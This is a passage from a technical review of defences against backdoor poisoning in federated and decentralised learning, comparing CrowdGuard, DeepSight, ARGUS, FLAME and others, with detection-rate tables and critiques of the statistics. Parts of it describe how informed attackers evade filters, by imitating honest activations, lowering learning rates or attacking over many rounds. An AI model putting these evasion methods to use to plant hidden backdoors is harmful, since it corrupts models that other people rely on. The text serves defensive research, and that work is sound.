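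This reliance also matters when clients have different data. A backdoor that affects only cars might be visible only to the one client with pictures of cars, and the server would then adopt the list of the clients who saw nothing. *CrowdGuard* still caught all four poisoned models in the test where each of ten clients held a different class. This suggests that the backdoor changed the activations for several classes, including some unrelated to its trigger.

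### Keeping the models secret

The enclaves hide the models even from the machines' owners, so a curious client cannot analyse the models to learn about other clients' training data. Before sending a model, the sender uses a process called attestation to check that the receiving enclave is genuine and runs the expected program. The clients' enclaves also check the server's enclave this way. The server's operator never sees the individual models, so the design provides the privacy of secure aggregation while still letting the server filter models.

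This protection depends on the hardware. Researchers have extracted data from enclaves by observing side effects such as how a program uses the processor's cache. Rieger and colleagues argue that these attacks, which read less than 100 bytes per second, are too slow to steal a model. At that speed, copying a model with 2.7 million four-byte weights would take at least 30 hours, while a client needs only half a minute to check a whole round. But an attacker reading 100 bytes per second could steal a 32-byte cryptographic key in about a third of a second, and with the right key could imitate an enclave or decrypt the models in transit. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, point to existing countermeasures and leave such attacks outside their threat model.

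### The cost of validation

Rieger and colleagues measured how long one client needs to check 20 models, on a server with an Intel Xeon processor and Nvidia graphics cards. The figures are averages of ten runs, in seconds:

| Step | Enclave | Processor, no enclave | Graphics card, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that the enclave is genuine | 0.1 | – | – |
| Receiving the models | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
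| Running the models | 19.7 | 10.5 | 4.8 |
| Computing the metric | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Tests and removal | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 29.5 | 18.1 | 12.8 |

Running the models takes two thirds of the time in the enclave, while the statistical part takes almost no time. Each client has 2,560 images, so 20 local models and the global model need 53,760 forward passes. A client could save time by using only some of its images, or by running the models on a graphics card with its own secure area.

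Memory could be a tighter limit. The client has to hold the activations of the global model and one local model at the same time, which Rieger and colleagues put at 94,218 numbers per image. At four bytes per number, that is about one gigabyte for all 2,560 images. The client can use less memory by processing the images in smaller batches, because after comparing two models it needs to keep only one distance per layer and image. The test machine had 128 gigabytes of secure memory, far more than most devices have.

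The larger problem is that every client has to download every model. If each model takes about 11 megabytes, 20 clients download 216 megabytes each, or 4.3 gigabytes in total. With 100 clients, each downloads 1.1 gigabytes and the total is 108 gigabytes, because total traffic grows with the square of the number of clients. For a word-prediction model with 20 million weights, like the one in the *DeepSight* experiments, each of 100 phones would have to download about eight gigabytes every round.

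Few phones also have a usable enclave, because manufacturers restrict which programs may run on the hardware, even though many phones contain it. A service with many clients could reduce both problems by asking only some of them to validate, but attackers could then outnumber honest clients among the validators. This risk is negligible when few clients are malicious. If the service draws 50 validators at random from 1,000 clients, attackers outnumber honest validators about 5% of the time with 400 malicious clients and about 19% with 450.

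In their slides for the 2024 NDSS security conference, Rieger and colleagues say *CrowdGuard* is intended for a small number of clients with powerful computers, such as hospitals that jointly train a model to find brain tumours. An extra half-minute per round matters little to these hospitals because training takes much longer, and they can buy servers with a suitable processor. According to the slides, Intel's federated-learning software, OpenFL, now includes *CrowdGuard*.

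### Detection by neighbours, without a server

Decentralised learning has no server to collect votes. Each participant, or node, trains a model, exchanges it with a few neighbours and averages the models it receives. A backdoor can spread from one neighbour to the next. In an experiment with 16 nodes on CIFAR-10, with non-IID data, a single attacker raised the honest nodes' average BA above 60%. The average for the attacker's direct neighbours eventually exceeded 80%.

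Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, propose a defence for this setting called ARGUS. Like *CrowdGuard*, it has participants test one another's models on their own data. But it uses only the output scores and their gradients, and each node tries to reconstruct the trigger itself. When a node receives a model, it does the following for every label $y$:

1. It takes a few of its own images that have another label $z$ and computes how changing each pixel would raise the score of $y$ relative to that of $z$. In symbols, this is the gradient $\nabla_x\left[f_y(x) - f_z(x)\right]$, where $f_y(x)$ is the model's score for label $y$.
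2. It averages these gradients over the images with label $z$, and repeats this for every other $z$. The strongest average becomes a first guess at the trigger.
3. It improves the guess with several more gradient steps and adds the result to its images.

The node flags the model if the best of these candidate triggers makes it classify enough images as the trigger's target label. This test can use very few images; Biswas and colleagues used at most one per class.

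This test alone raises many false alarms when the nodes' data differ. A neighbour with mostly pictures of frogs naturally sends a model that favours "frog", and a small change may be enough to push another image into that class. In the experiments, using this test alone kept BA low but severely reduced accuracy as the data became more skewed, because the nodes rejected too many honest models.

The node therefore asks the sender's other neighbours what they found. If the model contains a backdoor, several nodes should recover patterns in roughly the same place, because they are all looking for the same trigger. Patterns from false alarms depend on each node's own images, so they should look unrelated. A node rejects the model only if at least $\kappa$ other neighbours have recovered a pattern similar enough to its own.

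To compare two patterns, a node keeps only the strongest pixels in each (51 of the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 image) and measures their structural similarity with a standard metric. Biswas and colleagues set the threshold before training by generating 10,000 pairs of random, slightly blurred patterns and finding how similar two unrelated patterns can look by chance. The threshold for CIFAR-10 is about 0.42. They need neither the trigger nor any training data to calculate it, but they assume that false alarms look like these random patterns.

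$\kappa$ must be chosen to guard against two kinds of lie from malicious neighbours. They can shield an attacker by claiming that they found nothing, so every node needs at least $\kappa + 1$ honest neighbours, one to raise the alarm and $\kappa$ to confirm it. They can also try to frame an honest node by confirming a false alarm, so $\kappa$ should exceed the number of attackers expected nearby. With $\kappa = 3$, for example, malicious neighbours cannot protect an attacker that has four honest neighbours by denying the backdoor, and two malicious neighbours alone cannot get an honest model rejected.

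Each node also keeps a record of its earlier decisions. After several confirmed rejections in a row for the same sender, a node stops using that sender's models, and if the rejections continue, it excludes the sender permanently. This saves computation and limits the damage when the test occasionally misses a poisoned model.

Biswas and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10, handwritten characters and TinyImageNet, a larger set of everyday images. They report that it reduced backdoor accuracy (BA) from over 70% to below 7% in all settings. Accuracy stayed within five percentage points of a hypothetical defence that knows who the attackers are. Its advantage over the three existing defences they compared it with grew as the nodes' data differed more.

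Sharing the recovered pattern gives the other nodes more information than a yes-or-no vote. In *CrowdGuard*, if many honest clients reject the same unusual but honest model, the server cannot detect the mistake. In ARGUS, these rejections count only if the clients also found similar triggers. Each ARGUS node exchanges models only with its neighbours, so its workload depends on the number of neighbours, not the size of the network.

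This advantage depends on what the trigger looks like. Biswas and colleagues designed the method mainly for a small patch in a fixed part of the image, and assume all attackers use the same patch. The striped wall behind a car can appear anywhere in a photograph and at any size, so two nodes would probably recover different patterns and dismiss a real backdoor as a false alarm. *CrowdGuard* makes no assumption about the trigger's shape, but it works only if the backdoor also changes activations on images without the trigger.

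## How do detection rates compare on IID and non-IID data?

Honest clients with different data submit different models, so one would expect a filter to make more mistakes on non-IID data. The published rates barely show this. In *DeepSight*, Rieger and colleagues report no mistakes in their main tests on text and network traffic, and the *CrowdGuard* experiments of Rieger and colleagues gave perfect rates on every split of the data. (The *DeepSight* rates in this table follow from the precision and NPV in the paper.)

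| Method | Dataset | Clients' data | Models per round | PMR | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSight | Reddit posts | Non-IID, one user per client | 100 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSight | Network traffic | Partly IID | 100 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSight | MNIST | Split not stated | 100 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSight | CIFAR-10 | "IID rate" of 0.7 | 100 | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSight | CIFAR-10 | One label per client | 100 | 20% | 0% | 100% |
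| CrowdGuard | CIFAR-10 | One main label, from IID to a single label | 20 | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| CrowdGuard | CIFAR-10 | Two main labels, over the same range | 20 | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| CrowdGuard | CIFAR-10 | Dirichlet split and normal split | 20 | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| CrowdGuard | CIFAR-10 | A different label for each client | 10 | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| CrowdGuard | MNIST | Both extremes of the main-label split | 20 | 45% | 100% | 100% |

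*DeepSight* missed every poisoned model in both CIFAR-10 tests, where clipping removed the backdoor instead. Its score on MNIST was perfect, but the attack there was obvious because it cut main-task accuracy from 95.7% to 58.9% when no defence was used. *CrowdGuard* had the harder task in one respect, since its default poisoned data rate was 10%. *DeepSight* missed some poisoned traffic models at that rate, and its traffic result in the table comes from a test at 50%. The results table in *CrowdGuard* doesn't give the concentration parameter for the Dirichlet split, so readers can't tell how skewed those data were.

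Few other detectors have published detection rates for both IID and non-IID data. The output comparison by Zhang and colleagues has, and its TPR fell only from 100% on IID data to 99.4% on non-IID data, but the non-IID split was mild. FedCLEAN's perfect rates are for detecting sabotage, not backdoors, and the results for FLARE, FeRA and *BoBa* mainly measure attack success, not detection.

### Older filters on text and network traffic

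Rieger and colleagues compared *DeepSight* with several older filters on both of its main datasets. Each text client is one Reddit user, and people write about different things, so these data are non-IID. In the traffic test all clients monitor the same type of device, but in different homes and offices, so their data are partly alike. Apart from FLGuard, the older filters work as follows:

- Krum keeps the one model that lies closest to its nearest neighbours and discards all the others.
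- Auror looks for weights on which the clients form two well-separated clusters, and rejects a model that falls into the smaller cluster too often.
- AFA rejects a model if the angle between it and the average model is unusually large or unusually small.
- FoolsGold adds up each client's updates over all rounds and gives little weight to clients whose totals point in similar directions. It assumes that attackers share a goal and that honest clients have different data.

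The paper gives precision and NPV for each filter. The number of poisoned models is known, 10 of 100 for text and 25 of 100 for traffic, so one can work back to the TPR and TNR. FoolsGold's precision of 32.7% and NPV of 84.4% on traffic, for example, fit 55 flagged models, 18 of them poisoned. It therefore caught 18 of the 25 poisoned models and flagged 37 of the 75 honest ones. The same calculation for the other filters gives:

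| Filter | TPR, text | TNR, text | BA, text | TPR, traffic | TNR, traffic | BA, traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 90% | 0% | 100% | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| Auror | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 79% | 100% |
| AFA | 0% | 93% | 100% | 4% | 72% | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 100% | 100% | 0% | 72% | 51% | 100% |
| FLGuard | 100% | 57% | 0% | 100% | 77% | 0% |
| DeepSight | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

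FoolsGold made no mistakes on the non-IID text, but its precision fell from 100% to 32.7% on the traffic. Rieger and colleagues think this is probably because a household device does only a few things, so honest clients send similar updates and FoolsGold classifies them as a group of attackers. By contrast, FLGuard, which flags unusual models, wrongly flagged fewer honest models on the traffic (23%) than on the text (43%).

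Non-IID data therefore make detection harder for a filter that flags unusual models, but can make it easier for one that flags similar models. The two tests also differ in network architecture and PMR, so the table cannot show how much of each change comes from the data.

*DeepSight* was the only filter compared that made no mistakes on either dataset. It also made none on the text data with four other trigger sentences, or on the traffic data with any of 12 kinds of Mirai activity. But the traffic results appear to be for one device, a weather station. An appendix covers 24 device types (the main text says 22), and DeepSight accepted poisoned models for six of them.

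The appendix reports NPV, which can look high even when a filter misses many attackers. If a filter flags no honest models, then

$$\text{TPR} = 1 - \frac{1-\text{PMR}}{\text{PMR}}\left(\frac{1}{\text{NPV}} - 1\right)$$

At the paper's standard PMR of 25%, the fraction in front of the bracket is 3, and the six devices come out as follows:

| Device | NPV | Implied TPR |
|---|---|---|
| D-Link device | 98.7% | 96% |
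| Insteon camera | 98.7% | 96% |
| LiFX light bulb | 90.5% | about 68% |
| Nest camera | 84.6% | about 45% |
| TP-Link plug | 83.3% | about 40% |
| Ednet gateway | 75.0% | 0% |

Over all 24 devices, the average NPV is 97.1%, but the average TPR is only about 89%. The filter flagged honest models for just one device, a motion sensor. Precision for that device is 92.6%, which is consistent with two honest models among 27 flagged.

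The attack failed on three of the 24 devices even without a defence, with a BA of 0%. One of these is the weather station, which Rieger and colleagues name as their example device for the traffic experiments. However, their main comparison gives an undefended BA of 100%.

### Nine attackers among twenty clients

*CrowdGuard* includes a similar comparison on CIFAR-10. The paper is inconsistent about whether the most skewed split has a skew parameter $q$ of 0 or 1. It is more likely 0, because the appendix calls $q$ an IID rate with a default of 0, and the discussion of the comparison describes the default data as disjoint. Nearly all the experiments that do not vary the split use this default.

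The default round has 20 clients, nine of them malicious. (In one place the paper writes this share as 9/11, although the 45% it gives is 9/20.) All values are for a single round:

| Defence | TPR | TNR | Precision | BA | MA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Krum | 88.9% | 0% | 42.1% | 100% | 63.8% |
| FoolsGold | 100% | 9.0% | 47.4% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Auror | 0% | 100% | – | 80.0% | 68.4% |
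| CrowdGuard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 62.0% |

Krum has a TPR of 88.9%, but its BA is 100%, which is worse than with no defence. It discards 19 of the 20 models, including eight of the nine poisoned ones, and keeps the remaining poisoned model. The new global model is then a copy of the attacker's, with no honest models to dilute it. The damage from a missed model depends on how many honest models remain, so a TPR means little without the TNR.

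FoolsGold catches all nine poisoned models but also flags ten of the eleven honest ones. Rieger and colleagues explain that it fails when some honest clients have similar data. In this experiment, almost every client may have had data similar to another's. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, and the experimenters assigned them to the 20 clients by number, so each label probably went to two clients. The comparison also disadvantages FoolsGold because it covers only one round, while the method is designed to use each client's history.

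Auror flags nothing, so its results should match those without a defence. The BA is 80% in both cases, but the MA is 68.4% with Auror and 61.5% without a defence. The paper does not explain this gap. If it is ordinary variation between runs, differences of a few percentage points in the MA column are not meaningful. The BA column is also coarse, with every value at 0%, 80% or 100%, apparently because the test used very few triggered pictures, perhaps five.

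The MA column also suggests that the honest and poisoned models differed in more than the backdoor. FoolsGold accepted one honest model, and the result had an MA of 10.0%, the same as a model that gives every image the same label. Krum accepted one poisoned model, with an MA of 63.8%. Training for ten passes on a single label probably makes an honest client's model lose its ability to recognize the other nine, whereas the attacker's penalty for distance from the global model preserves that ability. If the remaining models were like these two, a filter could separate the groups without detecting the backdoor.

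This would make detection on the most skewed split easier than it looks, but it can't explain all of *CrowdGuard*'s perfect scores. The rates were the same on IID data, where honest clients have no reason to forget any labels. Weakening the attacker's penalty did not change the rates either. A clearer test would pair each attacker with an honest client that has the same ordinary data and the same penalty, so that the two differ only in the backdoor.

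The comparison leaves out the two most relevant competitors, *DeepSight* and FLAME (a later version of FLGuard). Rieger and colleagues argue that *DeepSight* fails when each honest client has only one label, because it relies on poisoned models being trained on fewer labels than honest ones. *DeepSight*'s own single-label test supports this, as the filter flagged nothing. They say only that FLAME's outlier test fails on non-IID data, and they do not test it.

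### What skewed data do to outlier tests

An experiment in *DeepSight* shows how skewed data can defeat an outlier test. Rieger and colleagues clustered the models by each of the filter's measures alone and treated those outside the main cluster as poisoned. Clustering by DDif, the change in label probabilities on random inputs, caught every poisoned model for the weather station at a PDR of 50%, but none on text. The 90 honest users' text models were spread widely, while the ten attackers' models formed a compact group because they all taught the same sentence. The algorithm therefore treated the attackers as the majority and the honest users as outliers. *DeepSight* avoids this mistake by using clusters only to find similar clients and using its label count to decide which are malicious.

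*BoBa* addresses the same problem by grouping clients according to their inferred labels. The paper argues that earlier filters group clients badly because they use weights or losses as a proxy for the data. With better groups, any filter designed for IID data can compare the clients within each group.

A grouping mistake affects every later step, so *BoBa* places each client in several groups. It tries to keep the groups equal in size, because verdicts from larger groups would otherwise be more reliable than those from smaller ones. It also tries to put every client in the same number of groups. *BoBa* reports a BA below 1% in its tests but does not report TPR or TNR.

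The best direct measurements of skew come from a rival defence. Li and Dai, in *BackdoorIndicator* (2024), trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 100 clients, ten per round, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.2, which is severe skew. One client in each round was malicious and attacked for 250 rounds. Honest clients used a learning rate of 0.05, and the attacker's rate varied. FLAME, which clusters the models, drops those outside the main cluster, then clips the rest and adds noise, had these results:

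| Attacker's learning rate | TPR | TNR | BA with FLAME | BA with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 55.8% | 83.0% | 66.8% |
| 0.025 | 1.6% | 56.0% | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| 0.04 | 38.8% | 59.9% | 90.8% | 79.3% |
| 0.055 | 100% | 66.4% | 13.0% | 88.1% |

These rates are consistent with FLAME discarding four of the ten models in every round. If all four are honest, it discards four of the nine honest models, or 44%. If one is the attacker's, it discards three of the nine, or 33%. Weighting these two cases by the TPR at a learning rate of 0.04 gives 40.1%, exactly the measured share of honest models discarded. Picking four models at random would catch the attacker 40% of the time, so FLAME does about as well as chance at 0.04. It does much worse at the two lower learning rates, where the poisoned model lies closer to the centre than many honest ones.

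At the three lower learning rates, FLAME also made the attack more successful than with no defence. Li and Dai explain that when the filter removes four honest clients and keeps the attacker, the attacker's weight in the average rises from one tenth to one sixth. Wrongly discarding honest models can therefore strengthen a backdoor as well as slow learning.

Li and Dai's other results don't support blaming skewed data for this failure, though they present it as a failure under heavy skew. When they repeated the test on more even data, with Dirichlet parameters of 0.5 and 0.9, FLAME did no better. At the attacker's highest learning rate, FLAME's TPR was 100% at a parameter of 0.2, 99.6% at 0.5 and only 54.4% at 0.9. At the lowest learning rate, it was 0% in all three cases. In these tests, the attacker's learning rate affected FLAME's TPR far more than the skew did.

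The effect of skew varied among the other filters. This table gives the share of poisoned models flagged, then the share of honest models flagged, at an attacker's learning rate of 0.025. A filter that flags at random would flag equal shares of both.

| Filter | Dirichlet 0.2 | Dirichlet 0.5 | Dirichlet 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 0.4% / 44.2% | 0% / 44.3% | 0% / 44.3% |
| FLAME | 1.6% / 44.0% | 0.8% / 44.2% | 0.4% / 44.2% |
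| RFLBAT | 0.8% / 13.1% | 0% / 13.4% | 1.6% / 13.7% |
| DeepSight | 6.0% / 6.1% | 7.6% / 5.4% | 22.8% / 10.8% |
| FoolsGold | 71.2% / 51.7% | 65.6% / 36.5% | 43.6% / 33.1% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 99.2% / 15.0% | 89.6% / 13.1% | 92.4% / 6.6% |

*DeepSight* did no better than chance on the most skewed data and somewhat better as the data became more even. FoolsGold caught fewer attackers as the data became more even, which is consistent with its failure on network traffic. All three splits are non-IID, so the table has no results for IID data.

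BackdoorIndicator, the method Li and Dai propose, tests each client's model separately. Before each round, the server trains the global model on unrelated images with random labels. Honest training usually worsens the model's performance on this extra task, while training on a backdoor helps preserve it, because triggered images also look unlike the ordinary images of their label. The server flags a client if its model still performs the task well. The TPR stayed near 90% or above on all three splits, but the share of honest clients flagged was more than twice as high at 0.2 as at 0.9, so a method that does not compare clients can still reject more honest models when the data are skewed.

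### How much can a perfect score prove?

*CrowdGuard*'s default round has nine poisoned models, and the filter caught all of them. If it misses each poisoned model independently with probability $m$, it catches all $n$ of them with probability $(1-m)^n$. The largest miss rate that a perfect score leaves plausible at 95% confidence is therefore

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With nine poisoned models, the bound $m$ is about 28%, so a filter that misses more than one attacker in four could still get a perfect score in such a round. With 49 poisoned models among 100, the largest attack in the paper, the bound falls to 5.9%. These bounds and the other calculations in this part are based on the published counts, because neither *CrowdGuard* nor *DeepSight* gives confidence intervals.

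Combining experiments strengthens the evidence. The CIFAR-10 tests cover 24 data splits: eleven values of $q$ with one main label, eleven with two, a Dirichlet split and a normal split. If each split was tested in one round with nine poisoned models, *CrowdGuard* caught all 216, and the upper bound on its miss rate is 1.4%.

Models in the same round share a global model, an attack and a set of validators, so a filter that misses one poisoned model may well miss the others. In the first round of training, *CrowdGuard* accepted every poisoned model. If the filter's mistakes affect whole rounds, the sample is effectively 24 rounds instead of 216 models, and the filter could fail in up to 12% of rounds. Repeating each setting with new clients and new random starting points would narrow this range, but the results table doesn't show how many times each setting was run.

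For that first round, the results table lists a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%, which contradicts the text. The voting procedure rules out these values because every client accepts at least its own model. The correct entry must be a TPR of 0% and a TNR of 100%, so anyone who quotes only the TPR column would report *CrowdGuard*'s one complete failure as another perfect score.

The perfect TNRs in the data-split tests are weaker evidence than they look, because the limit of nine removals equals the number of poisoned models in the default round. An analysis that removes those nine first can't then flag an honest model. Rieger and colleagues say that the PMR doesn't affect the outcome. But a lower PMR is a harder test for false alarms, because the filter could remove every poisoned model and still have removals left for honest ones.

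The *CrowdGuard* paper reports tests with one to eight attackers among 20 clients and with smaller groups of attackers among 100. Counting one round per setting, these tests include more than 300 honest models, and the filter flagged none of them. The tests apparently used the default single-label split, where honest models should differ most, so they are the paper's best evidence that *CrowdGuard* tolerates unusual clients. With a sample of this size, the true share of honest models flagged could still be about 1%.

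Flagging even a small share of honest models matters when attackers are rare, because precision falls as the PMR falls. If two of 100 models are poisoned, a filter with a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 95% has a precision of only 29%. If the filter flags only 1% of honest models, precision rises to about 67%, but one in three excluded clients is still honest. To reach 90% precision, the filter could flag at most 0.23% of honest models. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would require testing about 1,300 honest models without a false alarm.

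Many rounds in a real system may have no attackers. Rieger and colleagues tested *CrowdGuard* on 20 honest clients, 40% of whom had the same main label, and it flagged none of them. They do not say how many rounds the test covered. If it covered only one, even a filter that removed an honest client in one round out of eight would probably have flagged none. The box plot rule alone would have roughly that error rate if the scores were normally distributed. The 30 attack-free settings that Zhang and colleagues tested are better evidence about rounds without attackers.

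## Do the detectors hold against informed attackers and in outside tests?

*DeepSight* and *CrowdGuard* report high detection rates, but each defence's developers chose and ran the attacks themselves. Some of these attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker knew the defence and trained the poisoned models to look benign to it. A defence can pass these tests and still fail against an attack its developers did not think of, so tests by other researchers matter.

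### Attackers who know DeepSight

In one test of *DeepSight*, Rieger and colleagues had the attacker train poisoned models whose Division Differences (DDifs), the changes in label probabilities on random inputs, resembled those of honest models. They gave the attacker the round's honest models to imitate, which a real attacker would not have. Clustering by DDif no longer caught any poisoned model, but the filter's other measures still caught all of them.

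The table shows the TPR of each component alone, and of the complete filter, for one device in the network-intrusion test, a weather station:

| Attack | Cosine distance | DDif | NEUP | Label count | Complete filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates honest DDifs | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trains with a very low learning rate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Teaches three backdoors at once | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
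| Combines several techniques, PMR of 40% | 100% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The weather station may be an easy case. When results were averaged over nine devices, filtering alone did little against three simultaneous backdoors, so the filter must have missed poisoned models on some of the other devices.

The first attack also targeted only the DDifs. The cosine distances and NEUPs are computed from changes to the output layer, which may still differ from an honest client's even when the DDifs look similar. The test shows that an attacker has to deceive more than one measure, but the paper reports no attack on all of them at once. Rieger and colleagues would expect such an attack to produce a backdoor too weak to survive clipping and averaging.

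One of their tests supports this expectation. They used 200 clients, 80 of them malicious, and gave the attackers gradually increasing PDRs to blur the boundary between poisoned and honest models. The filter accepted 19 poisoned models with very low PDRs, which gave it a TPR of 76%. It flagged no honest models, and BA remained at 0%.

Other attackers did no better. One left the output layer unchanged, which would give most of the filter's measures nothing to detect, but its model never learned the backdoor. Another added random noise to its models at 36 different levels. BA was 0% at every level, but the highest levels had already damaged the backdoor in the attacker's own models, so those runs are weak evidence about the defence. In the word-prediction test, two groups of attackers each taught the model a different part of the trigger. This attack reached a BA of 64.5% without a defence,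 but the filter detected every poisoned model.

### Attackers who know CrowdGuard

In *CrowdGuard*, Rieger and colleagues tested nine levels of attacker adaptation to the defence, from 0.1 to 0.9. The true positive and true negative rates were both 100% at every level. They were also 100% when the attackers split into two groups with poisoned data rates of 10% and 30%. The result was the same when the attackers used two different backdoors, whether every attacker trained its model on both or half the attackers used one and half the other.

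If each of the nine settings was tested in one round, the defence could still fail in up to 28% of such rounds, at 95% confidence. The range of adaptation may also have been too narrow. Rieger and colleagues argue that an attacker who adapts too much can no longer teach its own model the backdoor, but they report that the attackers' local models had a backdoor accuracy of 100% in all their experiments. If this includes the adaptive experiments, none of the nine settings made the attacker adapt enough to weaken the backdoor.

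*CrowdGuard* tests two ways an attacker might adapt. The attacker either keeps the poisoned model's weights close to the global model's, or first trains a benign model and then imitates that model's activations. The first method made the poisoned models harder to recognise, so it became the default attack. This is surprising because the second directly targets what *CrowdGuard* measures. Activations may be hard to imitate, or the imitation may have been poorly tuned. The paper gives no separate detection rates for the second attack, which would help to decide between these explanations.

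*CrowdGuard* argues that it resists informed attackers mainly because an attacker can check its model only on images it has, so it cannot adapt the model to other clients' data. This is a good reason to expect some protection, but it does not prove that an attack must fail.

The protection it gives depends on how much the clients' data differ. If the data are IID, the attacker's images come from the same distribution as everyone else's, so a model that looks benign on one client's 2,560 images will probably look much the same on another's. The argument is stronger when clients hold different classes, but then attackers can pool their data. In the default experiment, the eleven honest clients come first in the numbering and each client's number determines its main label, so the nine attackers probably had examples of nine of the ten labels between them.

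Private test data also help only if the backdoor affects what the clients measure. *BaFFLe* tests models on clients' private data too, but it failed to stop the backdoor in Rieger and colleagues' own comparison. *CrowdGuard* measures much more than *BaFFLe*, but no theorem guarantees that a backdoor will show in its measurements. The cryptographic results on undetectable backdoors rule out any such guarantee that covers every possible network.

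Defences that don't inspect activations or outputs have a poor record against well-informed attackers. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven and reports that attackers who knew the defence and the honest updates broke them all, with one to four malicious clients out of 20.

### DeepSight in the BackFed benchmark

In *BackFed*, Dao and colleagues, who were not promoting a defence of their own, implemented 14 attacks and 17 defences in one system and tested them under the same conditions. The attackers do not know which defence the server uses, so the attacks are not adaptive.

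The CIFAR-10 experiments used a ResNet-18 classifier and 100 clients, ten in each round, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The experiments on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset split by writer, used a small image network called LeNet and 30 clients in each round. In both, 10% of clients were malicious and attacked whenever the server selected them. They poisoned 20 of the 64 examples in each training batch, a PDR of 31%. The CIFAR-10 model trained for 2,000 rounds without attackers, then for another 300 with the defence switched on, and then the attack ran for 300 rounds.

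The table shows *DeepSight*'s TPR and precision in rounds with at least one attacker. BA is averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. Dao and colleagues report the filters' BA only on CIFAR-10. The A3FL and IBA attacks optimise the trigger itself.

| Attack | TPR / precision, FEMNIST | TPR / precision, CIFAR-10 | BA, no defence, CIFAR-10 | BA, DeepSight, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 93.7% / 58.1% | 10.4% / 6.7% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
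| Pattern split among attackers | 93.7% / 59.8% | 16.6% / 11.4% | 37.8% | 24.3% |
| Edge case | 56.7% / 38.0% | 7.7% / 5.4% | 46.6% | 49.7% |
| A3FL | 93.7% / 56.5% | 2.7% / 1.3% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| IBA | 31.4% / 7.8% | 1.2% / 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, *DeepSight*'s precision was worse than chance against every attack. In a round with at least one attacker, about 15% of the models are poisoned on average, so flagging models at random would give a precision of about 15%. *DeepSight*'s figures for the fixed pattern imply that it flagged about a quarter of the honest models and only a tenth of the poisoned ones. In two of the five cases, BA was higher with the defence than without it.

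The filter did much better on FEMNIST. Against three of the five attacks, it caught 93.7% of the poisoned models, although about four in ten of the models it flagged came from honest clients.

The difference between the datasets fits how *DeepSight* works, since it looks for models trained on one-sided labels. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, and when each client's label mix is drawn with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, an honest client's most common label covers 38% of its images on average. An attacker with a PDR of 31% also has about 38% of its examples under the target label, because some of its clean images belong there too, so its data are about as one-sided as an honest client's. FEMNIST has 62 labels, and a writer's samples normally cover many of them, so an attacker who gives one label a third of the examples stands out. A FEMNIST round also has about three attackers among 30 clients, enough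 to form a cluster, while a CIFAR-10 round often has only one among ten.

The low TPR on CIFAR-10 matches the test results in the original paper and in Li and Dai. The backdoor's survival is a new result, because clipping had removed it in the original experiments.

Dao and colleagues describe *DeepSight* only as a filter and do not mention its clipping step, so their version may have left it out. But their separate test of clipping suggests that including it would not have been enough:

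| CIFAR-10, fixed pattern | BA, no defence | BA, clipping only |
|---|---|---|
| One round, updates scaled up | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| 300 rounds, random selection | 58.2% | 48.9% |

Clipping works well against a single large update but does little against ordinary-sized updates sent over 300 rounds. The original CIFAR-10 attack on *DeepSight* used scaled updates, and many of that paper's attacks were much shorter than 300 rounds. In *BackFed*, even an attacker who does not know the defence seems to escape the attacker's dilemma by attacking for longer.

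The BA of 100% for IBA exaggerates how badly the filters failed. Dao and colleagues note that optimised triggers had a BA of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker poisoned any model. Such triggers exploit weaknesses already in the honest model, which a server cannot remove by rejecting poisoned updates. At least two of the researchers also helped develop IBA, so they are not entirely neutral about it.

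### Other filters in the same test

No filter did well on both datasets. These are the results against the fixed pattern:

| Filter | TPR, CIFAR-10 | Precision, CIFAR-10 | TPR, FEMNIST | Precision, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 6.7% | 93.7% | 58.1% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% | 10.7% | 42.7% | 29.5% |
| RFLBAT | 36.2% | 26.3% | 23.5% | 18.1% |
| FLAME | 11.5% | 4.1% | 69.4% | 13.5% |
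| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 26.3% | 26.3% |

Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum, the best filter on CIFAR-10, the number of attackers in each round, which a real server would not have. Even so, it caught only about a quarter of the poisoned models on FEMNIST.

RFLBAT did better than chance on CIFAR-10 but missed nearly two thirds of the poisoned models. The paper that introduced it reported much better results, but at a PDR of 50%, compared with 31% here.

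BackdoorIndicator, which tests how well client models remember an unrelated task, caught between 67% and 100% of the poisoned models on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack, but its precision never exceeded 13.7%, about what a server would get by flagging everyone. In rounds without attackers, it flagged 99.1% of the honest models, and *DeepSight* flagged 25.6%. (The paper lists these two rates in its appendix on FEMNIST, but they fit the CIFAR-10 results better.)

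Li and Dai themselves reported 13.1% for CIFAR-10 with the same Dirichlet parameter, and the gap between that and the benchmark's result is too large to explain by chance. Either the method depends heavily on its settings or the benchmark's version does not work as intended, and we cannot tell which from the published figures.

The results do not cover *CrowdGuard*, *FLARE* or *BaFFLe*, three of the most relevant defences. Dao and colleagues assume that the server has no clean data, and criticise *FLARE* for needing some. Li and Dai's comparison does not include *CrowdGuard* either, so the evidence for its perfect detection rates still comes from the team that built it.

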